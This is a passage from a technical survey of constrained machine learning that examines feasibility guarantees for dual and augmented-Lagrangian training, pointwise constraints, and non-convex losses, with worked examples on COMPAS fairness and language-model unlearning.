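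### Where practice departs from the theorems

The bounds concern average losses over the whole population, while training uses a sample. Elenter and colleagues left the sampling error to future work. Their lemma also needs slack estimates that are correct on average at every step. This requires fresh data, but training in practice reuses the same data many times. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* bounds the effect of a finite sample on the optimal value, but not on the slacks of the trained model. A later paper, *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, derives explicit feasibility certificates for models produced by dual training.

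The theory also assumes that each training step nearly minimizes the Lagrangian. In practice, a step may be a single gradient update, and nobody knows ρ for a network trained this way. The evidence that single updates work is experimental. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the full minimization with one gradient step and reported that this "can produce feasible solutions" without a further procedure to recover them. On ten random splits of COMPAS, their method brought the rates of positive predictions for different groups close together.

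Their results were more mixed when they trained networks to solve a convection equation, using the equation and its boundary conditions as constraints. In the easier case, the average error was 0.6%, against 2.5% for a standard method with fixed penalty weights. In the harder case, it was 31%, against 56%. A network that met the constraints exactly would have had no error, so single gradient steps do not always get close enough.

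The theorems guarantee only near-feasibility. A violation of 0.001 is small in absolute terms, but on COMPAS it makes the divergence twice the permitted value. If the limit is a legal requirement, a model that exceeds it even slightly does not comply.

### A checking procedure

The first two steps below are practical judgement and do not follow from the bounds.

1. **Measure every slack on data that played no part in training.** The smallest group matters most. On an income dataset, one of Cotter and colleagues' mixtures violated a constraint by only 0.2 percentage points on the validation data but by 5.6 points on the test data, about as much as the unconstrained model. They put this down partly to a constraint on Black people with high incomes, of whom the validation data contained only 42. A rate estimated from 42 people has a standard error of up to about 8 points, so a violation of 0.2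 points says very little. If the engineer uses the held-out data to choose among iterates, the final check needs another set.

2. **Look at the size of the violations as well as their frequency.** Small swings around zero are normal. A slack that stays positive may mean that its multiplier is still rising, or that no model in the class can meet all the constraints. Large multipliers also deserve attention. When Barthakur and Chamon trained an image classifier with one constraint for each of 100 classes, the final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the test errors of the classes.

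3. **If the violations are too large, tighten the limit, lower the dual step size or enlarge the model.** The bounds support all three. A smaller step reduces ηS²/2 and a richer model reduces ν, although a larger model may also need more data. Tightening the limit by at least the bound would make the model meet the original limit. The bound is too loose to set the amount, so the measured violation is a more practical starting point, which is again a matter of judgement.

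In the constants example, a finer grid shrinks the violation but a smaller step does not. Tightening the limit by the observed violation, from 0.5 to 0.4, makes the run settle at φ = 0.4, the best feasible model.

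## Other ways to obtain a single model that meets the constraints

Tightening a limit until the trained model passes is trial and error. Later papers offer alternatives for different problems: the last iterate may keep moving above and below the limit, a limit on an average may be too weak for the purpose, or the losses may be non-convex even in the model's outputs.

### When the last iterate keeps breaking the constraints

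The ordinary Lagrangian charges for a violation in proportion to its size. In the constants example, φ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6 cost the same at the best multiplier, so training can return either. *AL-CoLe* adds a charge that grows with the square of the violation, an idea that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar worked out for non-convex problems in 1974. For a slack s, a multiplier λ and a penalty α > 0, the charge is

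A(s, λ) = λs + αs² if s ≥ −λ/(2α), and −λ²/(4α) otherwise.

The augmented Lagrangian is ℓ0(f) + A(ℓ1(f), λ1) + … + A(ℓm(f), λm). The second case of A keeps the squared term from penalizing a model that meets a constraint by a wide margin.

The table compares the two Lagrangians for the constants example.

| φ | Main loss | Slack | Ordinary, λ = ½ | Augmented, λ = 0, α = 5 | Augmented, λ = 0, α = 20 |
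|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.3 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | +0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | +0.3 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.82 |

With α = 20, the feasible φ = 0.4 is the only minimizer. Its value of 0.18 is also the best feasible loss, so the duality gap is zero. With α = 5, the best multiplier is about 0.41. The two middle models tie again there at 0.171, which leaves a duality gap of 0.009.

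Let p(u) be the lowest loss in the class when the constraint is relaxed to ℓ1 ≤ u. An ordinary multiplier closes the gap only if some straight line touches p at u = 0 and never rises above it. Here p is flat at 0.18 around zero and drops to 0.08 at u = 0.1, so no such line exists. A square helps because it replaces the line with a parabola that bends downwards, which meets the condition once α is at least 10.

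Training alternates as before, but each multiplier is now updated along the gradient of A with respect to λ, which is s in the first case and −λ/(2α) in the second. *AL-CoLe* takes steps of size 1/α and multiplies α by a fixed factor at regular intervals. The printed rule subtracts 2λ/α in the second case, which does not match the gradient and would make the multiplier negative whenever α is below 2, so it is probably a misprint. In the example with α = 20, the first round gives φ = 0.4, the multiplier stays at zero, and nothing changes afterward.

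#### What the augmented method guarantees

The duality gap vanishes under fairly mild conditions: the main loss is bounded below, the losses are continuous, the parameter set is closed, and the models that do reasonably well under slightly relaxed limits form a compact set. However, the best α may be infinite. To guarantee a finite one, *AL-CoLe* assumes that the losses are twice differentiable in the parameters, that the gradients of the binding constraints are independent, and that the Lagrangian curves strictly upwards at the solution in every direction the constraints leave open. The last condition is doubtful for large networks because their weights can often change in some direction without changing any output, and the Lagrangian is flat along such a direction. A finite α may still exist, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

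The feasibility result is the one that matters most here, and it follows quickly from the formula. Let D be the best feasible loss, and suppose that the dual function would still be within e of D if the penalty were smaller by δ. Take any model f whose augmented Lagrangian is within ρ of the minimum. Lowering the penalty by δ reduces the charge for a violation s by exactly δs² and never raises any other charge, so

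δ · Σ max(0, ℓi(f))² ≤ L(f, λ, α) − L(f, λ, α − δ) ≤ (D + ρ) − (D − e) = e + ρ.

Every violation shrinks to zero as e and ρ do. The argument covers every near-minimizer, does not assume convexity, and involves no richness error. The margin δ is necessary because, at α = 10 in the example, the gap is already zero but φ = 0.6 still ties with φ = 0.4.

The minimization must also be nearly exact. With α = 20, a training step that misses the minimum by 0.1 can return φ = 0.6, and the inequality (with δ = 10 and e = 0) permits exactly that violation. As with the earlier bounds, the minimization error is unknown for a neural network.

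*AL-CoLe* also bounds the effect of using a sample. If ζ is the largest sampling error of any loss, the solution of the sampled problem breaks each limit by at most ζ, and its main loss is within

(2 + Δλ)ζ + Δα·mζ²

of the best feasible value. Δλ is the larger of the multiplier totals for the population and sampled problems, and Δα is the larger of their penalties. Unlike the earlier bounds, this has no constant left over. It still vanishes only if the multipliers and penalty for the sampled problem stay under control as the sample grows. In the 2021 counterexample they do not. There, the better model misses the limit on the sample by an amount comparable to ζ, so the charge needed to exclude it keeps the bound at least as large as the difference between the two models' losses.

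#### The COMPAS rerun

*AL-CoLe* repeats the COMPAS experiment with the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians, using the same settings for both, including the learning rate of the multipliers. The augmented Lagrangian produced smoother multipliers and smaller swings in the slacks, especially for the harder constraints. Its last iterate was slightly more accurate than the ordinary Lagrangian's, and flipping the recorded gender changed 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary Lagrangian's last iterate.

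The ordinary randomized predictor did about as well as the augmented last iterate, but the ordinary last iterate was clearly worse on gender. This qualifies the 2024 finding that the last iterate and the randomized predictor perform alike. Both results can be right, because a last iterate is one point on an oscillating path, and the 2024 agreement may be partly due to where that run stopped.

Rahimi and colleagues object that the engineer has to tune the penalty alongside the multipliers, and that this is prone to ill-conditioning. A large α makes the training loss very steep in directions that change a binding constraint, but does not change its steepness in the others. Gradient descent then needs steps small enough for the steep directions, so it moves slowly along the rest. In the constants example, a small penalty fails because the run still alternates at α = 5. A richer class does not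 necessarily help. With the finer grid 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, closing the gap takes α = 100 instead of 10.

### When every example must meet the constraint

A limit on an average allows large violations for a few people. On COMPAS, a model can meet an average limit of 0.001 even if the divergence is 0.1 for 1% of people and zero for the rest. For a prediction near ½, a divergence of 0.1 is a change of about 22 percentage points.

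*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, including Chamon, 2026) instead requires the constraint to hold for almost every example the data distribution can produce. Each training example zn gets its own multiplier λn, and the Lagrangian becomes the average main loss plus (1/N) Σ λn·ℓ(f, zn), where ℓ(f, zn) is the slack on that example.

Rare examples make this much harder to learn from a sample. In their illustration, the model is a single number θ with loss (θ − 1)², and θ must not exceed x for any x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A learner with N samples is constrained only by the smallest, x₁, so it picks θ = x₁. If x is uniform, the error shrinks like 1/N. If values near zero are rare enough, it shrinks only like 1/log N, so more data hardly helps.

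Their remedy is to cap every multiplier at some γ. This is equivalent to letting each example exceed its limit with a penalty of γ per unit of excess, so the model violates the constraint on a few examples where meeting it would greatly worsen the objective. A lower cap improves the sampling bound but allows larger violations.

#### A diagnostic for the trained model

For non-convex model classes, *Everywhere Learning* guarantees only that at least one Lagrangian minimizer is good. That model meets the constraint on nearly all examples, and its main loss is near-optimal up to sampling error and the larger of two terms. One is a bound on the duality gap. The other is

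Δslack = −(1/N) Σ λn·ℓ(f, zn),

which the engineer can compute after training. For an exact minimizer, the average main loss on the sample equals the dual function value plus Δslack. In the constants example at λ = ½, this quantity is 0.05 for φ = 0.4, which is exactly the difference between its loss of 0.18 and the dual optimum of 0.13. For φ = 0.6 it is −0.05, and the negative sign reveals the violation.

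The diagnostic is useful for any exact minimizer that training returns, not just the "at least one" that the guarantee covers. The dual function value never exceeds the best feasible loss on the sample, so if the minimizer meets every sampled constraint, its loss is at most Δslack above that best value. The engineer still has to check each constraint, because violations and spare room can cancel in the sum, and an example with a zero multiplier contributes nothing to it.

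Boero and colleagues left open whether the 2024 result for all minimizers extends to pointwise constraints. *Learning Samples Importance*, a later paper by Boero and colleagues, largely fills this gap. It replaces the separate multipliers with a second model, such as a small network, that computes a multiplier from each example and never exceeds a cap Γ. For any exact Lagrangian minimizer at the learned multipliers, the average violation, counting examples that meet the limit as zero, is at most

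√((2M²/μ0)·(e + M(1 + Γ)ν)) + √(2M³(1 + Γ)ν/μ0) + ζ.

Here ζ is the sampling error of the constraint, e combines the sampling errors with the error of the multiplier model, and ν is now the largest difference at any input. The bound goes to zero as the sample grows and both models become richer.

A guarantee on the average violation is weaker than a guarantee for every example, since an average violation of 0.01 allows 10% of examples to exceed the limit by 0.1. But unlike an ordinary average constraint, it does not let examples below the limit offset violations on others.

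The same paper derives an augmented version of the bound, in which 1/α replaces M²/μ0 under the first root. Increasing the penalty α also raises the factor 1 + Γ in both roots, which eventually worsens the bound unless ν is zero.

#### Experiments, including a language model

*Everywhere Learning* includes a test on predicting whether a team of language-model agents will solve a coding problem. The problems came from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. Relative to ordinary training, training with capped multipliers raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The loss on MBPP, however, rose by 41.1%.

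The multiplier network did less well on a power-grid problem with hundreds of constraints per example. Its average violation was 2.70%, compared with 0.49% for a method with separate multipliers. Boero and colleagues present its generation cost, 3.63% below the reference optimum, as competitive, but a cost below the optimum more likely reflects the violated constraints than a better solution.

They also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that had learned 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They tried to make it forget 400 of these pairs while otherwise behaving as before. Each of the 400 had four constraints on the probabilities the model gave to the answer, 1,600 in all. Training with either separate or learned multipliers met the constraints on essentially the whole set, whereas standard unlearning methods left substantial violations. On text the model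 was meant to retain, its divergence from the original was 0.084 with learned multipliers and 0.106 with separate ones.

This is strong evidence that dual training can satisfy many constraints in a language model, but the constraints applied only to the 400 training pairs, so the experiment did not test whether they hold on new data. The learned multipliers also generalized poorly. On unseen pairs, their ranking had a correlation of −0.05 with that of separately computed multipliers.

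### When the losses are not convex in the model's outputs

The 2024 theorem and the guarantees for pointwise constraints on neural networks all require losses that are convex in the outputs. Rahimi and colleagues drop this assumption. They instead assume that no single input has positive probability and that the class contains every spliced predictor, meaning one that follows one model on some inputs and another model on the rest. The achievable combinations of average loss and slack then form a convex set, so the duality gap disappears.

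Splicing achieves the same averages as randomization, but with deterministic predictions. In the constants example, suppose a predictor could output 0.4 for half of the people and 0.6 for the other half, according to some continuous feature. Its average slack would be zero and its average loss 0.13, as with the randomized predictor, but a given person would always get the same prediction.

Splices are discontinuous, so smooth models cannot reproduce them exactly. Rahimi and colleagues therefore use a kernel class, a set of smooth functions that can approximate any splice arbitrarily closely. This approximation closes the duality gap, but it does not ensure that a single trained model is feasible.

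#### Why the multipliers reveal only an average

As the constants example showed, the best multipliers guarantee only that some average of the minimizers' slacks meets the constraints. That average is a supergradient of the dual function, and it may not match the slacks of any single model.

The closure-realization gap measures how much this matters. For each supergradient v at the best multipliers, find the minimizer f whose slacks are closest to v, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one constraint. The gap is the largest of these distances:

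ε* = sup over v of inf over f of max over i of |ℓi(f) − vi|.

For the constants example, this formula gives 0.1, because zero is a supergradient and the slacks of both minimizers are 0.1 away from it.

If the dual function is differentiable at the best multipliers, it has only one supergradient there. Each minimizer's slacks form a supergradient, so all minimizers have the same slacks, and the gap is zero. There may still be many minimizers, but all are feasible.

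The 2024 proof uses strong convexity to show that the dual function of the functional problem is differentiable. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because the argument also works when the Lagrangian has several minimizers, as long as they all have the same constraint slacks.

In reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions to collect reward, changing the objective can create differentiability. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. This makes the optimal policy for each multiplier unique and leads to guarantees for the final policy instead of a mixture. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method reaches an error of ε in on the order of 1/ε² policy updates when it solves each inner problem accurately, and 1/ε^3.5 when it makes one update per round after an accurate start. The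 results cover small tables of states and actions and a simple class of policies, not neural networks.

#### What the gap guarantees

Rahimi and colleagues show that, with enough data, each constraint violation is at most ε* plus any chosen tolerance, and the excess main loss is at most a constant multiple of ε* plus the same tolerance. When ε* is zero, enough data can therefore make both errors as small as desired. The guarantee applies to a minimizer chosen to match a suitable supergradient as closely as possible. Finding it may require a search among tied minimizers, which ordinary training does not perform.

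It also assumes that minimizers on the sample approach those of the population problem. Their general test for this condition works only when almost every input has a unique best output, which forces ε* to be zero. For positive ε*, they verify the condition by hand in one example, where ε* is ¼ and a minimizer can violate the constraint by exactly ¼.

The theorem also does not fully cover the measures that motivate it, such as false positive rates. It requires every loss to be bounded and to change at a limited rate with the model's output, but a false positive rate jumps when an output crosses the decision threshold. The theorem therefore applies to smoothed versions of these rates.

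Rahimi and colleagues criticize earlier guarantees for leaving an error that no amount of data removes. They attribute this error to using one fixed class of models for both the population problem and training, and object that it reflects a modelling choice rather than the learning problem itself. The 2024 bound has an error of this kind, but it shrinks as the model class grows richer, whereas a positive ε* is fixed once the problem and the kernel class are given. The difference is less sharp in practice. Rahimi and colleagues note that if the trained class grew faster with the data, it could imitate splices and push the violation below ε*.
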